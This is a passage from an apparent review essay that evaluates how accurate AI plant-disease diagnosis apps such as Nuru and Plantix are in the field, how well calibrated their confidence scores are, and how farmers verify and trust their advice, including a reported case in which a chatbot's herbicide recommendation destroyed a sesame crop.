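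The abstract compares the app's 65% with 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers. Untrained officers averaged 32% and untrained farmers 12%, both below these ranges, so the ranges probably cover only trained people. The app's lead over untrained officers and farmers was larger than the abstract suggests.

The mix of photos makes some of these scores look better than they are. Of the 170 photos, 69 showed brown streak, so answering "brown streak" every time would have scored 41%. The app averaged about that in 2018, and the untrained officers scored lower. The 2020 version scored well above it.

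The breakdown of the photos includes no healthy leaves. It lists 150 photos of the three main conditions, eight of mixed infections, eight of other problems such as mineral deficiency, and four that the experts could not diagnose. The test therefore couldn't measure how often the app or a person would find disease in a healthy leaf.

The test also took away most of what people use in the field. An officer standing by a cassava plant can turn the leaves over, look at the rest of the plant and ask the farmer about it. In the test, people had 15 seconds with a projected picture. Even the experts found only about three quarters of the brown streak and mite cases from pictures of single leaves. The app worked under the same limits, but it was trained on pictures of leaves. Nobody scored the officers or farmers on living plants, so the trial doesn't show that Nuru diagnoses plants better than they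 do in the field.

Mrisho and colleagues conclude that Nuru "can be as effective as experts" in identifying symptoms. Their evidence is that its six-leaf accuracy is similar to the experts' agreement with laboratory tests. But Nuru's accuracy was measured against the experts' opinion, not against laboratory tests. If Nuru finds 73% of the brown streak plants that experts recognise, and experts recognise 80% of infected plants, Nuru would find about 58% of infected plants, assuming it also misses the latent cases that experts miss.

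### The Plantix trial in India

CABI, an international organisation that works on crop pests and diseases, tested the Plantix app in a joint project with the company and described the results on its PlantwisePlus Blog. CABI and an Indian research foundation collected 52,000 photos of 19 diseases of rice, banana, capsicum, groundnut, eggplant and maize in the state of Tamil Nadu. Experts checked the labels, and Plantix then trained its model on the photos. In the 2019 monsoon season, experts from CABI and two research institutes then tried the app on 900 cases from the field.

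At first the app gave the correct diagnosis in just over 51% of cases. After its confidence was "adjusted slightly", the app returned a ranked list of up to three diseases. The blog reports that the correct disease came first "in 75% of such cases" and was on the list in 80%.

It is unclear what the 75% is a percentage of. If "such cases" means all 900, the number of correct first answers rose from about 460 to 675. Changing the confidence threshold for displaying an answer doesn't change which disease the model ranks first, so the model would already have ranked the right disease first for about 215 photos without the app showing it. That is possible if the original threshold was very high.

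The phrase could also mean only the photos for which the app produced a list. If there were 612 of those, 75% would be 459 photos, and the adjustment would have added no correct first answers. The blog says the app failed to detect the correct disease in the remaining 20% of cases, which fits the first reading slightly better but is consistent with both. The 51% figure is safer to quote because its denominator is clear.

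The longer list added only 5 points, so when the first answer was wrong, the second and third were usually wrong too. The blog attributes some of the failures to diseases that "are simply not well suited to diagnosis based upon image analysis", such as foot and collar rot in peanut, which attack the stem near the soil. A photo of the wilting leaves above could equally show drought or another root disease. Latent brown streak is harder still, because the leaves show no sign of it. Mrisho and colleagues suggest using a cheap field test for the pathogen itself in such cases, but no such test existed for the cassava viruses when they wrote.

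Plantix now advertises accuracy above 90% on field images, from a system that draws on more than 150 million photos. The app has had years to improve since 2019, so the claim may well be right. The two figures would be comparable only if Plantix, like the trial that found 51%, counted photos the app declined to diagnose, used a similar mix of diseases, and relied on experts who had seen the plant.

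### Other field tests and app reviews

Newer apps tend to score higher than Nuru or Plantix did, but in smaller or simpler tests. *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (Pagaduan, 2026) describes an offline app for farmers in the Philippines. The app had 96.93% accuracy on validation photos, and in the field it agreed with expert cacao technicians in 84.2% of cases. The drop of about 13 points is modest for this subject. But the field score depends on the technicians' opinion, so it has the same uncertainty as the cassava labels, and there was no laboratory check to measure that uncertainty.

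Researchers tested *LMRNet*, a small network for recognising rice diseases on phones, in the field on 180 photos, 30 for each of six categories. They tried three phones and counted an answer as correct only if the model's confidence was above 85%, which is stricter than usual. On one phone the app recognised 29 of 30 healthy plants. The 95% interval for that result runs from 83% to 99%, and 83% would mean about one false alarm for every six healthy plants.

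A later project gave Nuru to its intended users. *Scaling of digital extension tools (PlantVillage NURU app) for diagnosis of cassava* reports on 30 extension officers in Tanzania and Zambia who received smartphones and training. Both the app and the officers often misdiagnosed green mite damage, one of the two conditions on which Nuru had scored 93% with six leaves. The original 15 mite-damaged plants may have been easier to diagnose than those the officers saw.

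Someone choosing among apps would learn little about accuracy from reviews. In *Evaluating Plant Disease Detection Mobile Applications*, Siddiqua, Kabir and colleagues (2022) found 606 apps in three app stores and narrowed them down to 17. A software developer and two computer science graduates rated these on criteria such as layout, ease of use and battery consumption. For disease detection, an app got 5 points if it identified diseases automatically from a photo, 3 if it used a questionnaire and 1 if it couldn't identify them. The score didn't depend on how often the app's answers were right. Only Plantix combined plant identification, disease detection and treatment advice. Siddiqua and colleagues also point out that no accreditation exists to help users choose.

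### Whether a weak tool is better than none

An app that misses many cases can still be worth having if its users would otherwise miss more. The 2020 version of Nuru, for example, scored 65% on a test where untrained farmers scored 12% and trained officers 49%. In 24% of the untrained farmers' mistakes, they called a brown streak leaf healthy, which would leave an infected plant in the ground. The app is free and works offline. Most farmers can't get an officer to visit promptly, let alone an IITA researcher, so the app shouldn't have to match the best experts before it is released.

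This argument is right about what the comparison should be, but it needs more than a difference in test scores. A farmer who pulls up a diseased plant gains something, say B, by protecting the rest of the crop, and one who pulls up a healthy plant loses C. Let π be the prevalence of the disease, s the app's recall, and f its false alarm rate on healthy plants. If s₀ and f₀ are the same rates for the farmer's own judgement, following the app is better when

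π(s − s₀)B > (1 − π)(f − f₀)C

A farmer who seldom notices disease catches few diseased plants (a low s₀) but also mistakes few healthy plants for diseased ones (a low f₀). The projected photos could measure only s₀, because none of them were of healthy leaves. If 10% of the plants in a field have brown streak and the farmer would otherwise remove nothing, an app with s at 73% and f at 20% helps only if the benefit of removing a diseased plant is at least 2.5 times the loss from removing a healthy one. With f at 60%, the benefit has to be at least 7.4 times the loss. Both values of f are consistent with Nuru's results on the study's five healthy plants, so those results can't establish whether following the app would have helped.

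People can also get better at diagnosing plant disease without an app. Mrisho and colleagues gave a short training course to 30 extension officers and 50 farmers in western Kenya. The officers' average score rose from 35% to 50%, while the farmers' barely changed, from 30% to 31%. Half of each group then used Nuru for two weeks to inspect 100 plants. The officers' score afterwards was 50.5%, so using the app added almost nothing to what they had learned from the course. *CABI-led Plantwise training improves plant doctors' diagnostic skills by at least 10%* (Toepfer and Coles, 2023) reports similar benefits from CABI's training for "plant doctors", who advise farmers at local clinics. Where officers are available, the fair comparison is between the app and trained officers, or trained officers who also use the app.

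How well an app compares with human experts also depends on which experts are chosen. A founder of Plantix put human experts' accuracy at 60–70%, which is well above the trained officers' score in Tanzania and well below the trained researchers'. An app with 65% accuracy would be more accurate than the officers but less accurate than the researchers. The case for deployment is therefore strongest for farmers who have no adviser, and it depends on the app's false alarm rate, which trials should measure but seldom do.

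### Effects on harvests and pesticide use

The closest test of whether diagnosis from photos improves harvests used human experts in place of a model. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) reports a randomised trial in 257 villages in India and Kenya over three seasons. In half the villages, agronomists sent farmers advice based on phone photos of their crops. Farmers in the other villages got standard messages for the time of year.

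The personalised advice had no detectable effect on yields or crop damage. In Kenya it was associated with a 24% fall in pesticide spending, but that was the only significant result among ten comparisons of input costs by country. If the advice had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%.

The trial was a weak test of diagnosis in India, where no more than 27% of invited farmers enrolled in any season and at most 7% of the personalised messages dealt with a specific problem in the photos. In Kenya, more than half of the personalised messages did. The estimated effect on yield there was slightly negative, with a 95% interval from a loss of 19% to a gain of 12%, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Farmers who got personalised advice were no more likely than the others to think their advice suited their crop. Ceballos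 and colleagues conclude that getting farmers to read and use advice matters more than tailoring it.

This weakens the case for photo apps but doesn't refute it. The comparison was with generic advice, but many farmers get no advice at all. An app also answers within seconds when a farmer notices a problem, whereas the agronomists normally wrote once a fortnight.

Advice by phone can help farmers who would otherwise get none, though neither of the two trials described here tested diagnosis from photos. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Access to the service modestly increased yields and greatly reduced the likelihood of losing the crop, mainly in areas hit by certain kinds of weather. *The Grapes of App* (Yang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that training videos on a phone improved Chinese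 grape growers' knowledge and the growers' own ratings of their grapes.

Studies that didn't assign farmers at random report larger benefits. CABI's PlantwisePlus Blog describes a survey of nearly 1,000 chilli farmers in southern India, in which users of CABI's digital tools had 23% higher profits and used less pesticide. According to the CABI BioProtection Portal, one of the tools, its users made 10% fewer synthetic pesticide applications than non-users. Farmers who look for such tools may already be better informed or better connected. The tools are mostly guides to products and spraying, though one includes AI help with identifying pests.

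A trial of CottonAce came closer to testing a photo app directly. In 2021, Wadhwani AI compared pesticide use, bollworm damage and yield between two groups of farmers in 17 Indian districts. It acknowledges in its report that the data were too limited for a full analysis of impact, partly because it lacked figures on rainfall, temperature and sowing dates, all of which affect the pest.

ATAI's *Improving farmers' access to digital extension for pest and disease management* describes a pilot of Nuru with Kenyan farmer groups in 2022 and 2023. The pilot was designed to examine farmers' knowledge, productivity and income, and ATAI lists the results as forthcoming. PlantVillage+, a current app from the organisation behind Nuru, already has 400,000 to 500,000 users a month, its brand manager told iAfrica.

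Farmer.Chat, an AI chatbot from the organisation Digital Green, accepts photos and spoken or written questions. 60 Decibels (2025) surveyed 450 of its Kenyan users about how they applied its advice, but a survey of users can't show what they would have harvested without it. A randomised trial in Kenya, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, can show this, and its secondary outcomes include productivity and income. The trial gives farmers access to the app until the end of December 2026.

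## When users cannot check the answer

An app that diagnoses 65% of plants correctly gets about one in three wrong, and the farmer has to act without knowing which. The fourth premise assumes that users can catch these errors, but that depends on **verification**, which means finding out whether a particular answer is right before acting on it.

Trusting an app is different from being able to check its answers. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty. A farmer can trust an app and still check what it recommends, much as a pharmacist who trusts a doctor still checks the dose on a prescription. A farmer who distrusts the app may have no way to check it.

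An explanation doesn't show that an answer is correct. An app may list brown patches with pale edges as the reason for a late blight diagnosis, and that description can be accurate even if the leaf has a different disease. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them considered it more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

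A farmer who sprays and then watches the crop learns too late to verify the answer before acting on it. At best, the farmer learns whether to believe the next one. Even that is hard with plant diseases, because the result arrives long after the decision, as Massfeller (2025) notes in *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers' risk assessment*.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Anything that makes people more willing to accept every answer reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so a study of users has to measure both.

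### What a farmer can check against

Farmers can check the app's answer against their own judgement, which is free and immediate. However, farmers were right only 18–31% of the time, according to the abstract of *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*. A farmer will notice if an app names a disease of some other crop. Two diseases that look alike are much harder to tell apart, and the app is also most likely to be wrong in those cases.

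A trained person's diagnosis is more reliable than an app's, but few farmers can get a visit quickly. *Plant pest surveillance* describes an alternative in which farmers send a photo over the internet for human experts to diagnose. The expert doesn't have to travel, but has only a photo to work from, as the app does.

A laboratory test can find an infection that nobody can see. But someone has to take a sample, get it to the laboratory and pay for the test, and the disease may spread in the meantime. Even then, a positive test for a virus doesn't prove that the virus caused a plant's yellowing, and a negative test rules out only the pathogens that the laboratory looked for.

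The farmer can also wait a few days. Symptoms usually become clearer as a disease advances, but by then it may have reached more plants. If the farmer treats the whole crop and it recovers, the reason may be that the rain stopped. Treating a few rows first and comparing them with the rest makes it much easier to tell. The farmer can see within days whether a chemical harms the crop, but may need weeks to see whether it controls the disease.

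### When a second opinion agrees with the app

How much a second opinion helps depends on the accuracy of the person giving it. Suppose a plant has one of four equally likely conditions. The app is right with probability a and the other person with probability u. They make their errors independently, and when either is wrong, each of the three wrong answers is equally likely. They then agree either because both are right, which has probability au, or because both have chosen the same wrong answer, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − u)/3. Therefore

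P(app right | they agree) = au / (au + (1 − a)(1 − u)/3)

P(app right | they disagree) = a(1 − u) / (1 − au − (1 − a)(1 − u)/3)

The table is for an app that is right 65% of the time. The accuracies of 49% and 86% are the scores of trained extension officers and trained researchers in the Nuru photo test, although that test had more than four possible answers.

| Second opinion | Accuracy | App right if they agree | App right if they disagree | Other person right if they disagree |
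|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing | 25% | 65% | 65% | 12% |
| Trained officer | 49% | 84% | 53% | 28% |
| Trained researcher | 86% | 97% | 21% | 71% |

A user who is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so comparing answers doesn't help them judge the app, which is right 65% of the time whether or not they agree with it. When the researcher and the app agree, the chance that the app is right rises to 97%, and when they disagree, the researcher is probably right.

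When the officer and the app disagree, the app is still more likely to be right, so an officer who overruled it every time would lower the accuracy of the advice from 65% to 49%. In this model, overruling the app improves accuracy only if u is greater than a. But the disagreement is useful, because it lowers the chance that the app is right from 65% to 53% and so strengthens the case for a laboratory test.

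These figures depend heavily on the app and the researcher making errors independently. Suppose that 10% of plants have symptoms so misleading that both give the same wrong answer. Overall, the app is still right 65% of the time and the researcher 86%, and they err independently on the other 90% of plants. When they agree, their answer is then right 86% of the time, down from 97%. When they disagree, the researcher is right 87% of the time, so the app's answer gives the researcher almost no information.

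Such shared errors are likely because Nuru learned from experts' labels, and both experts and apps miss infections that cause no visible symptoms. A second app trained on the same images would probably share even more of Nuru's mistakes, so agreement between the two could be very weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

A person who sees the app's answer before forming an opinion isn't independent either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with 876 people in which some saw AI advice automatically. The advice reduced how often people withheld judgement by about 33 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by about 20 points. When there were stakes for accuracy, the loss of accuracy was about 13 points, but people were no more willing to withhold judgement. An officer who reviews an app's diagnosis should therefore write down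 their own before looking at it.

### The sesame field in Chuzhou

On 10 July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, asked a chatbot how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. Litchi News interviewed him and read the chat log, and 凤凰网安徽 republished its report as *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The chatbot wrote a complete plan for spraying two insecticides and two herbicides, haloxyfop and fomesafen, by drone. Wu followed it, and the next day his seedlings were dying along with the weeds. He lost 150 mu (about 25 acres) of sesame. IT之家, in *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), puts the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan.

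Fomesafen kills broad-leaved weeds in soybean fields, and sesame is a broad-leaved plant. A pesticide dealer near Wu's farm told the reporter that nobody should spray it on sesame. Agricultural technicians added that some other crops tolerate it, but only if the farmer aims it at the weeds rather than spraying the whole field. When Wu later asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, its answer also gave fomesafen as the cause.

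This was text advice, so the case doesn't show how well AI diagnoses photos. It concerns the next step, choosing a treatment, where an app that identifies every weed correctly could still recommend the wrong chemical. It is also a single case that became news because it went badly. 百姓关注, in *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), identifies the chatbot as Doubao, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* lists the product as not publicly confirmed.

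Wu could have checked. Anhui has a public farm hotline, 12316, where technicians answer questions about pesticides, and its townships have agricultural staff who visit fields. A reliable check that costs k is worth making whenever

(1 − p) × L > k

where p is the chance that the advice is right and L is the loss that the check would prevent. With 150,000 yuan at stake and a phone call that takes 10 yuan's worth of his time, the call was worth making if there was more than a 1 in 15,000 chance of a mistake. Spraying one corner of the field first would have revealed the problem overnight.

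Wu had no particular reason to think he needed to check the chatbot's answers. He told the reporter that he had used it for over a year to decide when to spray and fertilise, that its answers had been fairly complete, and that he had gone from half-believing it to following it entirely. A line of small print at the top of the chat said that AI output could be wrong and that users should verify it, but Wu had never noticed it. Because the same warning appears above every answer, it doesn't show which ones are dangerous, and a user who did notice it would soon have learned to ignore it.

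Relying more on a source that has been right before is sensible up to a point. Experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people do rely more on systems that they have seen to be accurate. But a record of good outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose Wu had asked 50 questions and his crops had done well after each answer. If every wrong answer would have caused visible damage, he could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% were wrong, because

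(1 − 0.06)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Many mistakes do no visible damage, though. Fertilising a week late may reduce the yield too slightly for anyone to notice. If only one wrong answer in five causes damage the farmer notices, the same 50 good outcomes are compatible with an error rate of up to 29%.

Both limits also apply only to questions like the earlier ones. A year of advice on timing and fertiliser is weak evidence about whether advice on which herbicide a drone can safely spray over young sesame will be right. The same recommendation might have been reasonable in a soybean field. Wu's experience was in effect a held-out test on his past questions, and it had the same weakness as a held-out test on PlantVillage. A wrong answer to the new question also had far worse consequences.

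### Confidence scores

If users can't check an answer themselves, the app might tell them how likely it is to be right. That works only if the app has good **calibration**, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

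ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, trained a ResNet-50 on PlantVillage and tested it on PlantDoc photos cropped to single leaves, using only the 21 classes that both collections contain. Accuracy fell by 67.7 percentage points to about 32%, but the network's average confidence on the PlantDoc photos was still 79.76%. A farmer who trusted that confidence figure would expect about four in five diagnoses to be right, when only about one in three were.

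The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a constant T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

A T above 1 makes the network less confident without changing which label comes first. Developers choose T using labelled photos that the network hasn't trained on. With PlantVillage photos, Xiang and colleagues got a T of 1.18, which would lower a confidence of 95% to 92% in a choice between two labels. With 199 PlantDoc photos they got 1.54, which would lower the same 95% to 87%. Before scaling, the gap between the network's average confidence and its accuracy was 0.48, so its ECE must have been at least that high. Scaling reduced the ECE to 0.36.

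Scaling can even make overconfidence worse. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) chose T on one collection of chest X-rays and tested the models on another. T came out below 1, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

In a vineyard study, by contrast, scaling worked well. *Confidence and uncertainty aware deep learning for reliable grape leaf disease diagnosis* (Ergün, Okumus and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on field photos of grape leaves and tested them on 500 new photos from Turkish vineyards. The better network was right about 74% of the time. Its ECE was 0.287 before scaling, so it must have been nearly certain of most of its answers. Scaling reduced the ECE to 0.038, even though the researchers had chosen T without using any of the Turkish photos.

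The test was easier than the one on PlantDoc because the networks only had to separate healthy leaves from diseased ones, the training photos also came from fields, and the researchers had left out leaves with ambiguous symptoms. A network that always answered "healthy" would have scored 60%. The result suggests that calibration can carry over to a new place when the change is moderate, but a developer needs labelled photos from that place to know whether it has.

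Good average calibration doesn't rule out confident mistakes. Ahmed and Abbas measured an expected calibration error of only 1.58% for their 120-class network on its internal test, yet the network gave 82 wrong answers with more than 95% confidence, 18 of them with more than 99%. They don't claim that the calibration would hold on photos from elsewhere.

Calibration alone also doesn't tell a user which answers to believe. An app that is right 32% of the time and reports 32% confidence for every photo is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a user pick out the right answers. Xiang and colleagues found a similar problem when they averaged several networks. The ECE fell to 0.063, but every system they tried, including this one, still had an error rate of at least 51% after declining to answer the fifth of photos it was least sure of.

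### Letting the app decline

**Abstention** means the app gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of photos it still answers. Zhong, Iqbal and Zhang (2025) tried an 80% threshold on PlantVillage's grape leaves, which fall into four classes. One network's accuracy rose from 88.90% to 93.27%, and the app discarded 13.52% of its answers, leaving coverage of 86.48%.

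The detailed results show which errors remain. The best single network, EfficientNet-B3, got 23 of 910 test photos wrong. The threshold discarded 49 answers, including 12 of the 23 errors. The other 11 errors were all leaves with black rot labelled as black measles. A weaker network, ResNet-50, classified 89 of the 195 black rot photos with at least 80% confidence. It got only 3 of them right and labelled 78 as black measles. A threshold removes low-confidence errors, but it can't remove a systematic confusion that the network has learned to make with high confidence.

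These were also photos from the collection that supplied the training data. In the PlantDoc test, Xiang and colleagues let their network decline the least certain 20% of photos, and 64.30% of its remaining answers were still wrong. This sounds as though the confidence scores were worthless, but no scores could have done very well. If a is the accuracy on all photos and c is the coverage, the lowest possible error rate is

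1 − a/c = 1 − 0.32/0.80 = 0.60

Declining photos at random would have left the error rate at 68%, so the scores achieved almost half of the possible improvement. The main obstacle was that the network classified too few photos correctly. Even with perfect confidence scores, it would have had to decline at least 64% of the photos to get the error rate down to 10%.

Networks also have trouble with diseases they were not trained on. Xiang and colleagues tested whether networks could recognise as unfamiliar 490 PlantDoc photos from seven classes missing from the training set. The score was the chance that a network would rate a random photo from an unknown class as less familiar than a random photo from a known one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and their best system scored 0.78. A threshold strict enough to reject most photos of unknown diseases would therefore also reject many photos of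 known ones.

A model can also give a shortlist of possible diseases. In **conformal prediction**, developers use a set of labelled calibration photos to work out how long the list must be to contain the right label in, say, 90% of cases. A list of one disease is a firm answer, while a list of five is close to declining to answer. The guarantee holds only if the calibration photos and the users' photos come from the same mix of images and labels. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed on medical images from a new source, and that recalibrating with 1,000 images from that source restored it. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a sprayer that recognises weeds kept its guarantee on new farms without any retraining of the network.

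Declining to answer is most useful when the farmer has someone else to ask. 60 Decibels found that 87% of 450 Kenyan users of the chatbot Farmer.Chat had no good alternative to it. Without an answer, these farmers may have to rely on their own judgement. That can still be better than a confident wrong diagnosis, particularly if the treatment is expensive or could damage the crop.

### Heat maps and fuller explanations

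A heat map colours the parts of a photo that contributed most to the network's answer. The common method, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly the predicted label's score depends on each feature in a late layer of the network, then adds up the features' contributions at each position in the image. If the bright area lies on the soil, the user has reason to doubt the diagnosis.

Such maps have given developers clues about why accuracy drops on new photos. In the PlantDoc test by Xiang and colleagues, the network's maps centred on lesions in PlantVillage photos but mostly on the background in PlantDoc photos. *TinyCNN* describes a similar pattern in networks including MobileNetV2, whose accuracy fell from 99.77% on PlantVillage to 28.57% on 252 PlantDoc photos. In both cases the researchers examined selected examples, so the maps suggest a cause for the drop but don't show how often it applied.

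A heat map is less useful to a farmer who has to judge one answer. Early blight and late blight both produce brown lesions, so a network that confuses them can highlight the right spot and still name the wrong disease. The map could make that wrong answer more convincing. To find out whether maps help, researchers would have to show people right and wrong diagnoses, with and without maps, and count how many of each they accept.

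*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment of that kind outside farming, with other forms of explanation. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. The table compares the plainest interface with a richer one.

| | Plainest interface | Richer interface |
|---|---|---|
| People followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| People overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The richer interface made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They handled the advice correctly in about 67% of trials, compared with 62% for the plainest interface, but only because the advice was usually right. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the richer interface would help only when the AI was right more than 47% of the time:

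p × 9.6 > (1 − p) × 8.4, so p > 0.47

With a classifier that is right on 32% of field photos, an explanation that makes users more likely to accept its answers would make their decisions slightly worse. Such explanations are therefore most harmful for the models that most need checking.

### Whom farmers believe

Farmers who already use a chatbot tend to say they trust it. In Kenya, 99% of the Farmer.Chat users surveyed by 60 Decibels called its recommendations trustworthy. The interviewers also asked what farmers had done after their recent questions and compared this with the chatbot's replies. Two thirds reported acting on a reply, and 80% of those described an action that at least partly matched it, so about half of the users seem to have followed at least some of its advice. Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the survey can't show whether farmers were justified in relying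 on it or relied on it too much. The sample may also have missed people who tried the chatbot and gave up on it.

Other farmers turn down advice that could help them. In *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked 250 German farmers how much they would pay for advice on spraying wheat with fungicide from a human adviser or an AI tool. For most farmers, the AI had to outperform the adviser by 11–30% to seem equally valuable. If the two performed equally well, the AI had to be 21–56% cheaper.

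The choices were hypothetical, and the larger figures were extrapolated. According to a conference version of the study, *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (2025), the stated success rates for both kinds of advice were 85%, 90% or 95%, so the AI's lead was never more than 10 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* similarly notes that many producers prefer human experts even when automated tools give accurate recommendations.

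The Kenyan and German results are compatible, because the German farmers were choosing between an AI and a human adviser, while most of the Kenyans had no such choice. The researchers had also told the German farmers the success rates. Real users rarely have that information, and without it a cautious farmer may be right to refuse advice that later turns out to be good.

Having an officer review each answer might satisfy both groups. In the Ghanaian system described in *Pezego-HITL* (2026), an AI drafts the recommendation and an extension officer checks and edits it before the farmer gets it. The 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that knowing an officer had verified the draft increased their trust. *Pezego-HITL* treats this as proof that purely automated advice lacks credibility, but the survey had no comparison group that received unreviewed advice. Farmer.Chat's users also trusted a chatbot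 without that review.

More trust helps only if the review catches mistakes. If an officer approved every draft, farmers would trust the advice more, but it would be no more accurate. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, an officer who is right 49% of the time would agree with the app on 38% of plants, and 84% of those shared answers would be correct. The officer could pass those answers on and send the other 62% of plants for a closer look. Officers may well do better than 49% when they can examine the plant, so a trial should record how many wrong drafts they correct and how many correct ones they make wrong.

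Two registered trials will add evidence on parts of this problem. One is *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate, 2026), which plans to randomly assign 317 villages to three groups. In the first group, extension agents will learn to use Farmer.Chat. In the second, they will also encourage farmers to use it. The third is a control group. The trial will involve more than 300 agents and 2,600 households.

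Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, are testing whether telling farmers about uncertainty helps. In 240 Nigerian villages, some maize growers get a chatbot that gives single estimates of what fertiliser will earn them, and others get one that describes a range of outcomes. The trial runs until the end of 2027. It deals with uncertainty from harvests and prices, so it won't show whether farmers can make good use of being told how uncertain an app's diagnosis is.

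## Whether more data, adaptation or larger models close the gap

A remedy may raise a classifier's field score only because it makes the classifier better on every kind of photo. **Robustness gain** is what remains after allowing for that, the field performance beyond what the model's higher test accuracy alone would predict. If b(h) is the field score that ordinary models with a held-out score of h achieve, then for a new model with held-out score h and field score F

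robustness gain = F − b(h)

Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 90% on held-out photos score 50% on farms, and those that score 95% on held-out photos score 55% on farms. A new classifier that scores 95% and 55% has no robustness gain, because it does only as well on farms as ordinary classifiers with the same held-out score. One that scores 90% and 60% has a gain of 10 points. Held-out scores on PlantVillage are already close to 100% and can barely improve, so only a robustness gain could close a gap like the one from 99% to 31%.

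Few studies test enough models to estimate b(h), so in practice one has to compare models with similar held-out scores. A field score can also be misleadingly high if the researchers used photos from the target field to choose their method, or if the model's pretraining data included the test photos.

### Removing backgrounds and mixing collections

A program can find the leaf in each photo and blank out the rest, so that a classifier can't learn from soil, paper or weeds in the background. Ahmad, Gamal and Saraswat (2023) tried this in *Toward Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*, using five CNNs and five collections of corn leaf photos and testing the networks across collections. Their best result, 81.60%, came from a network trained on cut-out leaves from CD&S, their own field collection. Training on PlantVillage plus field photos from CD&S or PlantDoc gave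 between 77.50% and 80.33%.

The 81.60% is the highest score among many combinations of network and training data, so a developer who had to pick one combination in advance would probably have got a lower score. The lead of about one point over mixed training is also too small to show which remedy is better, particularly as the training photos differed. Measuring the effect of removing the background requires comparing the same network on the same photos with and without the background.

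In *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification*, Fenu and Malloci (2022) made that comparison on 1,204 field photos of coffee leaves, half healthy and half with rust.

| Network | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without background | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 87.0% | 73.3% | 13.7 |
| InceptionV2 | 85.4% | 72.9% | 12.4 |
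| EfficientNetB0 | 82.9% | 71.3% | 11.6 |

Accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points when a program removed the background from the photos. The program may have cut away parts of the diseased leaves. The background may also have helped to predict the label, because the networks were trained and tested on photos from the same collection. In that case, removing it would lower the held-out score even if it made the network better on other farms, so we can't use that score alone to determine why accuracy fell.

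In external tests, blacking out the background raised Paul's macro-F1 on unfamiliar rice collections by only 0.066 on average, and lighting and camera still affect how the leaf itself looks. Insects may be an exception. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* describes isolating the leaf as indispensable for diagnosing pests, because the affected areas are smaller and vary less than disease symptoms do.

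The benefit of mixed training probably comes from the field photos, not the mixture. In *AgriPath*, both CNNs did slightly better in the field when trained on field photos alone.

### Training on field photos

Field photos are harder to classify even for a network trained on them. When Fenu and Malloci trained MobileNetV2 separately on two collections of apple leaves, it scored 99.35% on PlantVillage and 87.31% on field photos. ResNet50 scored 92.67% and 54.41%.

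A wheat classifier called CerealConv did much better. *Classification of wheat diseases using deep learning networks* reports that it correctly classified 97.05% of photos of healthy plants and four leaf diseases, taken in fields and glasshouses. On a smaller set, it was 2 percentage points more accurate than the best of five pathologists. The researchers also masked parts of the images and concluded that the network was using the right information.

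How well this result applies to other farms depends on how the researchers split the photos between training and testing. The abstract doesn't say whether they kept whole fields out of training. If they shuffled the photos before splitting them, the test measured performance in familiar fields. Shibuya and colleagues found macro-F1 scores above 98% in familiar fields and much lower scores in unfamiliar ones, so a score of 97.05% is what one would expect if the test used familiar fields.

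The comparison with pathologists is inconclusive because those photos came from the same collection. Unlike the pathologists, the network had learned from similar photos, possibly of the same plots. The masks are better evidence because they make it less likely that the network relied on the background, but it could still have relied on the light falling on the leaves. Outsiders can't easily check this because *Wheat disease images (small dataset)* (2023) contains only 999 of the 19,172 photos, and the rest must be requested.

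### Adapting without labels

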